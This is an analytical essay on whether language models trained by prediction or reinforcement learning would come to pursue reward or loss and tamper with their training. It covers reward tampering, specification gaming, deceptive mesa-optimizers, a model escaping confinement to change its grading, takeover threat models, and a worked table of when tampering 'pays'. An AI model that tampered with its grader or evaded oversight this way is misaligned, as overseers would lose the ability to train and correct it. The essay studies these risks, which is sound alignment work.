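He did withdraw one argument, the one about order. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it appeared early in reinforcement learning, and that an agent at that stage wouldn't yet know what reward is. He had been picturing a robot that learns everything from scratch. But a language model trains on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

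This is one reason why he now considers reward optimization likelier than he did in 2022. Another is that a model that has learned the stereotype of the reward-obsessed AI, and takes itself to be an AI, may behave that way. He also now thinks it is fairly easy to get language models to prioritize whatever one wants, including reward. For example, one could instruct a model to maximize its reward and then train on the results. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimizer without such a push.

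The argument he withdrew keeps much of its force for pretraining. A network starts pretraining with random weights and no concepts. It learns common words, then grammar and facts, and it can learn what a loss function is only from text that it can already process rather well. By the time it could think about its loss, it has a great deal of machinery for predicting text. Any thoughts directed at the loss would therefore develop late, though they might still take over some of that machinery afterwards.

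### The two gradients

Turner's essay mentions in passing that a similar lesson applies to loss. The formulas show how similar it is. After an agent takes an action a and receives a reward R, a basic policy-gradient method changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η R ∇ log π(a)

Here η is a small step size, π(a) is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change in the weights that makes that action more likely. The reward multiplies the change, so a larger reward moves the weights further in that direction.

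Suppose that an agent does its task well 70% of the time, does it badly 29% of the time, and tampers with its reward the other 1%, by running a command that sets the reward to 10. For simplicity, let the updates act directly on the three raw scores behind these probabilities, with a step size of 0.1. If the agent tampers once, the raw score for tampering rises by 0.99 and the other two fall by 0.70 and 0.29. The probability of tampering goes from 1% to about 4.5%. After the agent tampers a few more times by chance, it tampers most of the time.

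Algorithms usually subtract a baseline from R, so that only better-than-expected rewards strengthen an action, but a reward of 10 would still strengthen it if the agent normally gets 1. The agent has to try an action before an update can strengthen it, so if the probability of tampering were one in a trillion, training would in practice never reinforce it. Turner accepts all this. He agrees that an agent that hits its reward button by accident early on would become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

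Now the predictor. Write z for the raw scores and p for the probabilities that softmax makes from them. The loss on the recorded token is

L = −z(recorded) + ln(sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

The derivative of the last term with respect to any one score is that token's probability. The first term subtracts 1 for the recorded token only. So the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw scores is

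p − y

where y is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for the rest. If p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the third token is the recorded one, the gradient is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so the third score rises and the others fall. With a step size of 1, again applied directly to the scores, the third token's probability goes from 0.10 to about 0.32 and its loss from 2.30 to 1.12 nats.

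The gradient p − y contains no term for what an output caused or for the value of the loss. The policy-gradient formula does contain the reward R, so overwriting R before the update changes the update. If a predictor somehow overwrote its logged loss of 2.30 with zero, the gradient would still be (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), and training would still teach it to predict the third token.

Changing the label changes the gradient. If the model had the label switched from the third token to the first before scoring, the gradient would be (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the update would teach the model to predict the first token in that context. The update would not credit the model for making the switch, because the calculation treats the label y as a constant. If y depended on the model's behaviour, the true gradient of the loss would include another term for how the label changes with the model's output, but the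 training program doesn't compute that term.

The bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows the effect of this omission. Announcing a 97% chance of a run gives the lowest expected loss, 0.25 nats, although the actual chance is then about 94%. Suppose a forecaster publishes many such forecasts and trains on the outcomes by ordinary gradient descent. The average gradient on its raw score is the announced probability minus the actual one. At 97% this is about +0.03, so the updates lower the forecast until it reaches 90%, where the announced and actual probabilities are equal. A forecaster that starts above 60% ends at 90%, and one that starts below 60% ends at 10%. The expected loss at both points is 0.33 nats, which is worse than at 97%. Training moves away from the forecast that would minimize the loss because each update takes the outcome as given.

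Training the same forecaster by policy gradient, with the negative of the same loss as its reward, can produce a different result. Unlike the first procedure, this one gives the forecaster credit for its influence on depositors. The forecaster would try various announcements and receive each reward after depositors had reacted. Announcements near 97% would bring the highest average reward, so with enough exploration the training would settle there.

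One might object that cross-entropy training is itself a kind of reinforcement learning, and *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a precise sense in which it is. Each token prediction is a complete episode in which the model samples a token. The reward is 1/p if the model samples the recorded token, where p is the probability it gave that token, and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.1, the model samples the recorded token one time in ten and gets a reward of 10 when it does. The average policy-gradient update is then exactly the cross-entropy update. The training program can compute this average directly, so training can make the recorded token more likely even if the model never samples it.

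The equivalence doesn't make reward tampering possible, because the derivation needs a reward that depends only on the preceding text and the chosen token. Wu and colleagues describe the recorded token as a static property of the context, fixed by the dataset. They also train models with up to 20 billion parameters on altered rewards, such as a small positive reward for plausible wrong tokens or a penalty for implausible ones. The models' predictive accuracy was about the same, but their probabilities became either more or less concentrated. These altered rewards are still fixed functions of the text and token, so no action outside the prediction could raise them.

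So Turner's main point, that the training signal shapes a network but the network need not represent it or want it, applies unchanged to prediction. The case against learned tampering is stronger for a predictor than for his robot, because the robot might press the button by accident and so learn to press it, whereas training would not make a predictor that accidentally falsified its log more likely to do so again.

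However, the formula doesn't show that a predictor has the objective of matching the text. One network might estimate which token the text contains, while another calculates which probabilities would give it the lowest loss. If both arrive at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), both get the same gradient on their outputs. They differ in how they compute those outputs, and which method training would favour is a separate question (simplicity is one consideration). The absence of a reward for tampering also doesn't protect against a network that has low loss as a goal for some other reason and has never had the chance to act on it.

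### Selecting for tampering and failing to correct it

Christiano made the point about selection in the 2019 discussion under Dai's post. Turner worried that a model might hack its grader, and Christiano answered that gradient descent doesn't optimize for this behaviour. He granted that a model that did it anyway would stop being updated, but said the same is true of a model that interferes with its training in any other way or copies itself onto another computer. Hacking the grader is then one of many things that a model with goals of its own might do, and it doesn't need a separate theory.

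How much training would still correct a model that tampers with it depends on what the model changes. A model that falsifies only the log gets the usual updates and keeps learning to predict. A model that replaces each hard label with a token it already gives a probability of 0.99 gets gradients no larger than 0.01, so its weights hardly move. A model that shuts down the update step stops changing. The last two would persist, but ordinary training wouldn't have steered other networks to become like them.

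In the same thread, a commenter named Ofer described a different training procedure, under which persisting and being selected are the same thing. The procedure randomizes all of a model's weights if the model fails at an episode's goal and leaves them unchanged if it succeeds. After a very long time, we should expect to find a model that succeeds in every later episode, if such a model exists, because every other model eventually gets randomized. A model that had taken control of the grader would be one example. Christiano agreed about this procedure, because any model that lasts under it must keep succeeding, but he saw no obvious mechanism that would have the same effect in ordinary algorithms. Ofer came to agree about gradient descent but thought the argument might still hold for evolutionary algorithms, which keep or discard whole models.

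Gradient descent isn't entirely free of this effect. Training uses random batches, which add noise to the weights, and if that noise happened to put a network in a state where it could block its own updates, the network would stay there. But working out where the labels are and how to alter them takes many coordinated steps, and no update would reinforce the early steps for leading to the later ones. A network would more plausibly acquire such skills because they help it predict text about computers, and then use them for a goal it acquired in some other way.

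The post on capabilities researchers has a thought experiment about such a trainee. Alien scientists hold a human captive and train her to predict alien text. When she gets a word wrong, they operate on her brain to make the right answer more likely next time. The surgery ends after enough correct answers. One day an instructor leaves the answer card in view, and the captive starts giving nearly perfect answers, with an occasional deliberate mistake to avoid suspicion. She wants a high score only because it will stop the operations.

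A reader objected that the captive had goals before her training began and a network doesn't, which limits what her case can show about how such goals arise. The card also illustrates how the gradient can select for copying an answer that leaks into a network's input. Copying lowers the loss, and the update strengthens whatever did the copying. This is specification gaming, since the card leaves the labels and the scoring unchanged. The protection from p − y covers learning to change the labels or the score, but not learning to exploit a flaw in the data.

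### Prediction trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train next-token prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) give a model the beginning of a text and ask it to reason in writing before it names the next token. The model writes eight responses for each position. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. A policy-gradient method then makes the rewarded responses, including their reasoning, more likely.

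A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, using only the tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. On the hardest of three sets of held-out tokens, the trained model predicted the correct token 23.75% of the time. The original model was correct 20.43% of the time when it predicted in the ordinary way, but only 1.41% when it had to reason first. On the easiest set, the trained model was correct 45.11% of the time, compared with 41.60% for the original model predicting in the ordinary way.

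The reward also changes what counts as a good prediction. Under the log loss, a model that estimates a 60% chance for one token and 40% for another does best to report those probabilities, but when only an exact match earns a reward, it does best to name the likelier token every time. Dong and colleagues tried other rewards, including one that gave partial credit for wrong answers to which the model assigned high probability, and got about the same results.

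The same update formula applies to this predictor and to Turner's robot. The predictor samples an action, the training program computes a number, and that number multiplies the update. If the model could run commands and one of its eight responses used a command to replace the true continuation with its own guess before the comparison, that response would receive a 1. The update would then make every part of the response more likely, including the command. Under cross-entropy, the same swap would have received no credit.

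In the published experiment the model had no such access. It could only write text, which a simple rule compared with continuations fixed in advance. Dong and colleagues argue that such a rule leaves less room for reward hacking than a learned grader does. So the method removes the protection that came from the gradient but keeps the one that comes from the model being unable to reach the label. A developer who later gave such a model tools during training would lose that second protection too.

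The published reasoning samples are mostly about the text. One gives "examples" and "steps" as likely continuations of a passage on calculating the magnitude of a vector, and includes a question about what came next in the original. If these samples are typical, reward follows and strengthens thoughts about the document rather than the score, as one would expect from Turner's argument. The evidence is weak, though, because the model was prompted to work out the next token, and a few written samples can't show what else the network computes.

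Specification gaming did occur with an earlier method of this family. In 2024, Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained models to write a short rationale before each prediction and rewarded rationales that helped. According to Dong and colleagues, models tend to exploit such a reward by repeating the target token in the rationale, which makes the token easy to predict whether or not the rationale explains anything. A direct reward for correct answers doesn't offer this shortcut. The shortcut isn't tampering, because it leaves the recorded text and the scoring unchanged.

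*RLP* (2025) also rewards helpful reasoning. The reward for a thought is the log-probability that the model gives to the recorded token after the thought, minus the log-probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives to it without one. If a thought raises the probability of a hard token from 0.05 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.30 nats. The recorded token is still fixed, but the score also depends on the copy, which is an average of the model's recent versions. If the model became worse at predicting without thinking, the copy would gradually become worse too, and later thoughts would score higher. The update for any single thought doesn't push the model toward this, because it treats the copy's log-probability as a constant, just as p − y treats the label as a constant.

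In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026), a model continues a text for several tokens at points where it is uncertain. The reward is the average similarity between the network's internal states for its own continuation and those for the true one. This differs from ordinary pretraining in two ways. First, the model's early tokens become the context for its later ones, so training can reinforce an opening because it makes the rest easier to match. Second, the reward compares internal states instead of the tokens themselves. If the network being trained supplies those states, it is part of the measure used to score its own output, and two different texts could score as similar because the network represents them alike.

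None of these methods rewards a model for changing the recorded text, because none gives it a way to do so. But they are usually applied to a model that has already been trained. Dong and colleagues, for example, started from a pretrained model that had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. Before their first update, it had very probably been trained on text about rewards, graders and AIs that cheat graders. Turner withdrew his argument about order because of this kind of situation.

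## Which objective training would favour

As long as tampering is impossible, the text-matching, gap-minimizing and stored-loss objectives lead to the same loss on every token, so ordinary data cannot distinguish them. If training produced one of them, which one would depend on the learner's inductive biases, meaning its built-in preferences among networks that fit the data equally well. It might favour simpler networks, for instance, or ones that are easier to reach from random starting weights.

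Suppose an idealized learner gives each candidate objective a starting weight that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, then multiplies that weight by the probability the candidate gives to the data. If the stored-loss objective takes 20 bits more to describe than text-matching, it starts about a million to one behind. Both candidates give every token the same probability, so the odds are the same after a trillion tokens. If the stored-loss objective took 20 bits fewer, it would be ahead by the same margin. Gradient descent isn't this learner, and nobody can yet measure the description length of a goal inside a network. But when two objectives make the same predictions, any learner's choice between them depends on its biases. So people who disagree about the likely objective mostly disagree about which one is simplest, and about whether their predictions are exactly the same.

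### Dai's memory location

*Partial Agency*, a forum essay from September 2019, asks why learning systems so often pursue a goal through some channels and ignore others. For example, when a belief disagrees with the facts, we change the belief, although changing the facts would also make the two agree. *Partial Agency* argues that supervised learning, which includes next-token prediction, produces this one-way fit by default. Suppose a network could answer one question in a way that raises its loss by 0.1 nats but lowers its loss on a later question by 2 nats. The gradient on the later question strengthens any computation that exploits the easier question, whether or not it helped make the question easier. The computation that changed the first answer is penalized for the 0.1 nats every time but shares the reinforcement from the later gain with computations that didn't contribute to it, so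 it should tend to die out. The essay allows that a mesa-optimizer could be an exception, because all the gradients might then feed through one coherent structure.

Dai objected in the comments that this addresses manipulating later questions but not the current one. Training might produce a mesa-optimizer with a loss-directed objective, defined by the memory location that stores the loss or the one that stores the label. Such a model would answer a very wide range of questions well and would tamper only once it became capable enough.

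Another commenter agreed that this was possible but would have been very surprised to see it, because they expected mesa-optimizers to have goals that are simple, fast and easy to specify in terms of their input data. For people, avoiding pain is such a goal, since nerves signal pain directly. Spreading one's DNA is harder to specify, because nobody can want that without a complicated picture of the world that includes DNA. Wanting a low value in a particular memory location is similar, since the model needs a detailed picture of the computer it runs on before it can have that goal.

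Dai asked whether a model with simpler goals would do as well as one that cares about the stored loss. If it wouldn't, and the data were diverse enough, further training with enough computing power should eventually produce a model that cares about the stored loss.

Dai's answer works against simple goals that predict worse than a more complicated one. A model that aims only for grammatical sentences will lose to one that also knows what the sentences are about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) drops such proxies from its list of candidates for the same reason. But the answer doesn't apply to text-matching, a simple goal that predicts exactly as well as the stored-loss objective. Text-matching also meets the other commenter's requirement, because the network receives each label as an input one position later, so a model can specify "the next token" in terms of its input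 data.

### Errors in the labels

A third commenter gave a more specific reason why training might favour a model that aims for the stored label. The developers of a question-answering system want accurate answers, but some of the labels they train it on will be wrong. A model that aims for whatever the label's memory location contains will match those wrong labels too, so it will score better than a model that aims for accuracy.

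This is a strong argument against a goal of telling the truth. In the earlier Sydney example, the loss of a model that reports its confidence in the truth is about 0.04 nats per sentence higher than that of a model that matches the copies. For the idealized learner, about 340 such sentences would cancel a 20-bit head start.

The argument fails against text-matching because the labels are the record, so both contain the same errors. A text-matching model therefore predicts "Sydney" exactly as often as a model that cares about the memory location.

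Errors can also enter later, between the web page and the loss calculation. Suppose a bug in the data loader turns every curly quotation mark into a question mark. A model that predicts the original web page will do badly on these tokens, while a model that predicts the text used in the loss calculation will learn to predict question marks. Training therefore favours the second model. It does not favour predicting what is later recorded in the log, because the log plays no part in the weight updates.

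The loader bug also doesn't favour a model that would change the label over one that takes it as given, because both predict the question mark. A model can learn from label errors which text to predict, but not whether to treat that text as something it might alter.

### Whether a goal can move

The same commenter also described how a model could start with the right goal and lose it. In this scenario, an AI keeps improving its picture of the world and has marked one concept in that picture, "accurate answers to our questions", as its goal. As it learns about itself, it forms a second concept, the contents of the memory location that holds the answer, and links the two because they always have the same value. The mark might then spread to the memory location, or move there entirely, so that the AI's goal would be certain bits in memory instead of accurate answers. The commenter thought this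 was at least possible, even after training had ended.

Similarly, a person may start saving to buy a house and end up caring about the bank balance. The commenter compares the process to an "ontological crisis", in which an agent revises its picture of the world and has to decide what its old goal refers to in the new one. A predictor might face such a decision if it learned that "the next token" is physically a pattern of charges in a chip.

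But a predictor can't easily notice the agreement. It receives each label once, as its next input, and has no separate view of the memory location, so it can't observe that the two match. It would have to infer this from what it has read about how training works. From the same reading, it would learn that the next token also matches the file on disk, the backup copy and usually the original web page. Turner's question about the robot and the blue walls applies here. Why would the goal move to this correlate and not to one of the others?

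On the other hand, if the goal did drift from the text to the memory location, ordinary training would not correct it, because the outputs would stay the same. The story is therefore hard to rule out, but it gives no reason to expect that particular drift. It also requires a system that keeps learning. If the weights are fixed after training, the goal can shift only within a single conversation or document, where the model might reason its way to a new interpretation of its goal.

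### What each goal costs to specify

In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues argued that the prediction goal is very simple, which seems to contradict the comparison with DNA. They measure a goal's complexity by how much description it needs in a model that already understands the world well, since every model with a low loss must have that understanding. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, they argue, and if all that remains is to minimize the cross-entropy loss, that "should be almost trivial to encode". Satisfying human preferences, they say, would take many bits to specify even with a perfect model of the world.

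Both claims can be true, because they concern different goals. Hubinger and colleagues have in mind a calculation on expected data. Under the log loss, the network's best output is its forecast of the next token, which it can give without any concept of a computer. The 2019 comment was about a physical memory location. To care about that, a model has to represent the machine, identify the right location and work out how its own outputs affect it. A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory has 80 billion one-byte locations, so specifying one by address alone takes about 36 bits. A description such as "wherever my loss ends up" might be shorter, but the model would still have to connect it to the rest of its picture of the machine.

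The claims also differ in what they count towards a goal's complexity. The 2019 comment includes the knowledge needed to understand computers, while Hubinger and colleagues assume the model already has it. A language model that has read thousands of pages about training has the concept of a stored loss whether or not it cares about that loss. For such a model, the memory location is much simpler to specify than the comparison with DNA suggests. Text-matching is still the simpler objective, but only by the complexity of pointing to the location and linking outputs to it. The simplicity argument against a stored-loss objective is therefore strongest early in pretraining and weakens as the model learns about machines like itself.

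Researchers disagree about how soon a model learns about its own situation. Hubinger and colleagues expect pretraining to reward this knowledge only slightly. Jacob Pfau questioned this in a comment, suggesting that the knowledge becomes more useful as developers clean their datasets more thoroughly. Hubinger agreed that it has some value in pretraining and pointed to a list of ways it could improve predictions. For example, a model might use an understanding of how people curated its data, or look at its own structure to predict other AI systems or papers about machine learning.

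Text-matching also has hidden complexity. A model needs some rule for which text counts as its data in unusual cases, such as when several data streams would fit or when nobody is left to collect any. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a deceptive model, which predicts well during training only because doing so serves a different long-term goal, could do without such a rule. In each unusual case, it could do whatever would gain it the most power. It would still have to specify its long-term goal, though, so the comparison depends on whether that goal or the rule about data is simpler. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers collect training data as straightforwardly as possible, to keep the honest model's rule short.

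### How selection treats a goal aimed at the log

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines these biases with the pressure from training. In its account, a motive gains influence over a model when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen that motive. To predict which motives a model will end up with, one estimates how much each motive promotes its own selection, then adjusts for the learner's biases, much as one would update a prior on evidence. The essay is about reinforcement learning, but one of its examples fits a predictor closely.

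How well training selects for a motive can depend on what the model is able to do. For example, a model might be motivated to raise the reward numbers in the log files. If its best way to do this is to pass the test cases, the reward used in training rises too, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the log files directly, doing so leaves the reward used in training unchanged, so training doesn't strengthen the motive.

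Likewise, a stored-loss predictor does as well as a text-matching model while it can lower the logged loss only by predicting. Once it can write to the log, it has no further reason to predict, but the updates still favour whatever improves prediction. The stored-loss objective can therefore survive ordinary selection only while the model cannot write to the log or does not do so. A model that swaps its labels is different because an easy label shrinks the update itself, as the comparison of gradients showed.

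The essay also gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce motives aimed at the score. Developers train models in many environments with different tests and graders. A model with a separate habit for each grader does poorly in a new environment, while a model that works out what will earn reward can adapt. The essay compares this with the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing texts.

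This reason largely disappears in pretraining. Reward may be the only thing that a coding test and a conversation grader have in common, but in every pretraining example the task is to predict the next token of a text. A text-matching model already has a goal that covers all of them. When it meets an unfamiliar kind of document, thinking about its loss adds nothing to thinking about the document.

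Speed also favours a predictor that cares about the data. The essay suggests that drives tied to particular contexts may beat general score-seeking because they skip a step of reasoning. A loss-directed predictor has to get from "I want a low loss" to "so I should predict this text". In pretraining it has to do this within a single pass through the network, and any layers it uses for this step are unavailable for the prediction. The step might take very little computation if the network stores the conclusion, but then the network has less use for the reasoning that led to it.

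### How tightly training selects

Even if a model that cares about its loss would get the lowest loss, enough training would not necessarily produce one, because training doesn't always find the lowest loss a network can reach. Developers usually stop a run when they have used up the planned computation, while the loss is still falling. Ordinary training can also miss better weights, since a small network that learns to copy a larger network's probabilities can reach a lower loss than the same small network trained only on the original data.

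Reinforcement learning leaves similar gaps. According to the behavioral selection essay, many current models probably never learn some forms of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never try them during training. The essay predicts that even dangerously capable models won't have been optimized hard enough to behave in the way most likely to get them selected.

This weakens Dai's reply further. If training leaves some avoidable loss, imperfect goals and bundles of habits can survive alongside better ones, and training need not push a model towards whichever goal would predict best in the limit. One can reasonably take the amount of loss as given and ask which network is easiest to reach at that level, but the answer again depends on inductive biases that nobody can compute. Training clearly favours networks with low loss, but it doesn't follow that it favours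 networks that think about the loss.

### Cohen on reward and imitation

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, has argued that advanced reinforcement learners would probably tamper with their reward, but that imitation learners, which learn to predict what a person would do next, are probably safe. Pretraining on human text is a form of imitation learning, so his reasons for treating the two cases differently are directly relevant to what a predictor would care about.

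The argument about reward comes from *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 article by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Cohen explains it in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent concludes that the second hypothesis is right. Its best long-term plan is then to take control of the camera and make sure nobody can ever interfere.

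The conclusion depends on six assumptions:

- The agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't begin with an overwhelming preference for the hypothesis about the box.
- Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
- Its possible actions are rich enough that some sequence of them would give it control.
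- It can outplay the people who try to stop it.

Cohen doesn't think these assumptions must hold, and he has designed an agent that violates the one about planning. A program that only plays chess would violate the assumption about initial preferences. "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that scores chess games, so the program would never test that theory.

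Asked about Turner's argument that reward isn't the optimization target, Cohen describes an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game it must find out what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Anything it observes has a physical source that it could interfere with. Cohen adds that an agent far better than any person at getting reward is probably trying to get it.

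A predictor in pretraining isn't in this situation. Its task is the same in every document, so it never has to find out what counts as success. It doesn't observe its loss, so it has no score to treat as evidence. It also couldn't run anything like the test with the sheet of paper, because it would have to make the label and the stored loss disagree and then observe which one it had been pursuing. Cohen describes supervised learning as something like a very short-sighted form of reinforcement learning, concerned only with the next reward. He thinks sufficiently short-sighted agents wouldn't run such tests, because a test would use up too much of the time they care about.

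Cohen and Hutter argue for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* by pointing out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. Advanced imitators should be good at imitating humans, and an imitator that gained such control would be doing it very badly.

This argument concerns what the imitator will do and doesn't depend on the people it imitates being nice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that we should expect a model trained on human text to absorb the full range of human goals, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power. A prompt can call up a character with goals the prompt doesn't mention. A text-matching predictor would reproduce that character faithfully, so its output could be unsafe even if its objective is the safer of the candidates. Cohen and Hutter respond to a related worry, that an imitator might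 continue a story in which an AI takes over the world. They argue that a human writing such a story doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that writer would describe a takeover without giving a workable plan.

That reply depends on the limits of human ability. Hubinger and colleagues agree that we have no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people imitated. But they think a predictor could surpass anyone in its data, for example by predicting what more capable people in some imagined future would write. The more a developer uses a predictor this way, the less reassuring it is that nobody has taken over the world so far.

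### What the optimizer thinks its choices do

Cohen and Hutter also consider whether some part of an imitator could pursue a goal of its own. They trace one version of this worry to a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Predicting very well sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to and think about. A component that made these decisions in order to predict accurately would be a mesa-optimizer, and it might realize that power over the outside world would help it predict.

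They answer by asking what the component would believe about the effects of its choices. In what they call Model N, its choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction. In Model M, they change the state of a computer on Earth, which could affect everything around it. Both models fit the component's past equally well, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation finished. Model N is much simpler, so the component should rely on it. A component that relies on Model N has no reason to look for a way to alter a label, because in that model its choices can't affect labels.

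Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M adds complexity even if a good predictor already needs a detailed picture of Earth, including the computer. An agent must be able to evaluate choices it doesn't end up making, but a description of Earth includes only what the component actually does. To find out what would happen if it did something else, the component needs an extra rule that inserts each possible choice into the right computer.

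Their reply supports text-matching over both loss-directed objectives, but how strongly depends on the size of the extra rule, which they don't estimate. A model that has read detailed accounts of how language models run could assemble much of Model M from what it already knows, so the difference may be smaller than for an imitator that had only watched people work. Still, nothing in ordinary pretraining rewards a network for adding the rule.

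In the interview, Cohen says that an agent that has to understand cameras and computers anyway needs little extra to represent the hypothesis about the camera. This resembles the objection he rejects for imitators, but a reinforcement learner in the real world acts on its surroundings throughout training, so it already needs a model that connects its actions to Earth. It only has to work out where, between the box and its own computer, the reward comes from. The component inside an imitator lacks that connection because it has never had an effect on its surroundings that it could learn from. Cohen and Hutter also stress that reinforcement learners are trained to be as competent as possible, and imitators to be as human-like as possible.

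Their last argument concerns a deceptive component that imitates people during training while waiting for a chance to do something else. Throughout training, it only approves the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write. Gradient descent should therefore replace the component with a constant, or reuse its weights for something that improves the predictions. The behavioral selection essay similarly suggests that if schemers never need to do anything in training except get reward, their other tendencies might fade until they want only reward.

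The same reasoning applies to a loss-directed predictor. On every token of pretraining, its deliberation about how to lower the loss ends in a decision to predict the text. Deliberation that always reaches the same decision adds nothing to the prediction, so training could remove it and leave a model that just predicts. Cohen and Hutter qualify this argument because it depends on the network's architecture. If the same weights are used for deliberation and prediction, the deliberation is harder to remove, although they expect it to degrade even then. The argument also holds only if the decision stays the same. If later training gives the model tools and rewards it for results, deliberating about the score can lead to actions other than predicting the text, and some of those may earn more reward.

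## Whether caring about the loss gives a reason to interfere with training

Suppose that training did produce a predictor with a loss-directed objective, however likely or unlikely that is. On nearly every token it would behave like any other predictor, because predicting well would be its only way to lower the loss. It would have a motive to tamper only if four conditions held at once:

- The model knows that a training process is scoring its output.
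- Something it does can affect the score, the label or later data.
- The effect falls within its scope, meaning the part of the loss that it cares about.
- It expects the attempt to save more loss than it costs in accuracy.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that an AI with no chance to tamper during training may reason about the possibility afterwards, and come to see its past rewards as the product of a particular mechanism. A predictor that had been aiming for low loss in some vague sense might likewise start aiming specifically for a low recorded loss after reading how laboratories train models.

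Whether the model can affect anything depends on its surroundings. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) works out an agent's incentives from diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. An agent can have an incentive to influence a quantity only if arrows lead from its decision to that quantity and from there to something it values. In ordinary pretraining, arrows run from the prediction and the label to the loss, but none runs from the prediction to the label. Even a model that cares about minimizing the gap between prediction and label therefore has no reason to try to influence the label. An arrow from the prediction to the label does appear if depositors read the forecast, or if the model gets a command line on the training machine.

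A model might not need practice to interfere with its training. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a reward function is a computer program, so an agent that maximizes its observed reward may have an incentive to change the program's code or output. People can see how such a change would raise the reward, and the paper finds no principled reason why an advanced learner couldn't.

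### What a model could change

Dai worried about a model that takes over its own grading. In his scenario, the model at first lowers its loss by making better predictions, because choosing a better output is far easier than altering anything else. But better predictions can lower the loss only so far. For example, no predictor can average a loss below 0.69 nats on the result of a fair coin toss. Meanwhile, the model learns more about the world, including the computer that runs it. Eventually it finds a flaw in how that computer handles its output, uses the flaw to escape its confinement, and changes how its predictions are graded.

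What a model would change depends on its objective. Only a stored-loss model has reason to change the stored loss value, but both kinds of loss-directed model have reason to change the label. Both also have reason to influence future data if their objectives cover later predictions, and could do so by, for example, encouraging people to write more repetitive text. A text-matching model has no reason to do any of this.

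### How scope changes the calculation

Suppose that honest prediction gives a model a loss of 2 nats on some token, which means it assigns the recorded token a probability of about 0.14. The model could instead shape its output to exploit a flaw in the grading. If the exploit works, the loss is 0. If it fails, the grading program scores the output as an ordinary prediction. The output wasn't designed as a prediction, so suppose it gives the recorded token a probability of only two in a billion, for a loss of 20 nats.

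Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds. The model's loss on this token is 2 nats if it doesn't make the attempt, and its expected loss is 20(1 − p) nats if it does. A model that cares only about this token therefore has a reason to make the attempt only if p is above 90%.

Now suppose that success also saves 2 nats on each of a million later tokens, and that the model cares about those too. In general, if honest prediction costs H, failure costs F and success saves S later on, the attempt pays when

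p > (F − H)/(F + S)

| Scope | Later saving if the attempt succeeds | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| This token only | 0 | 90% |
| This token and 1,000 more in the same document | 2,000 nats | about 0.9% |
| This token and a million later ones | 2,000,000 nats | about 1 in 100,000 |

The threshold depends much more on scope than on the penalty for failure. Widening the scope from one token to a million lowers the threshold by a factor of about 100,000. Raising the penalty from 20 to 40 nats moves the one-token threshold from 90% to 95% and roughly doubles the threshold for a million tokens.

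The same formula gives the size of the deterrent needed. If engineers caught a failed attempt and moved the model to harder text, adding 2 nats to its loss on each of the million tokens, the threshold would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 50%. A penalty confined to the current token can't raise the threshold this much for a model with a wide scope.

It also matters whether the model cares about its total loss or its average loss. The loss on a token is never negative, so a model that wanted a low total over all later tokens would do best if there were none, and it might welcome the end of the training run. A model that wanted a low average would gain nothing from the run ending, but could gain from a long supply of easy text.

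A narrow scope makes tampering much less attractive but doesn't rule it out. Ofer, the commenter who described the weight-randomizing procedure, raised an odd case in the discussion under Dai's post. An oracle that cares only about its current answer might cause people to run many copies of it that are almost certain to get the lowest possible loss, perhaps because they run on very reliable hardware. It would do this to raise the probability that it was itself one of those copies, not because it cared about them. This requires an oracle that is unsure which copy it is and reasons about that uncertainty in a peculiar way, and Ofer agreed that training would penalize the behaviour if it appeared during training.

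### An agent that makes its own inputs predictable

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out what a predictor would do if it met all four conditions. The agents in the paper are idealized versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world and represents any way the agent could alter what reaches its senses. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at each step.

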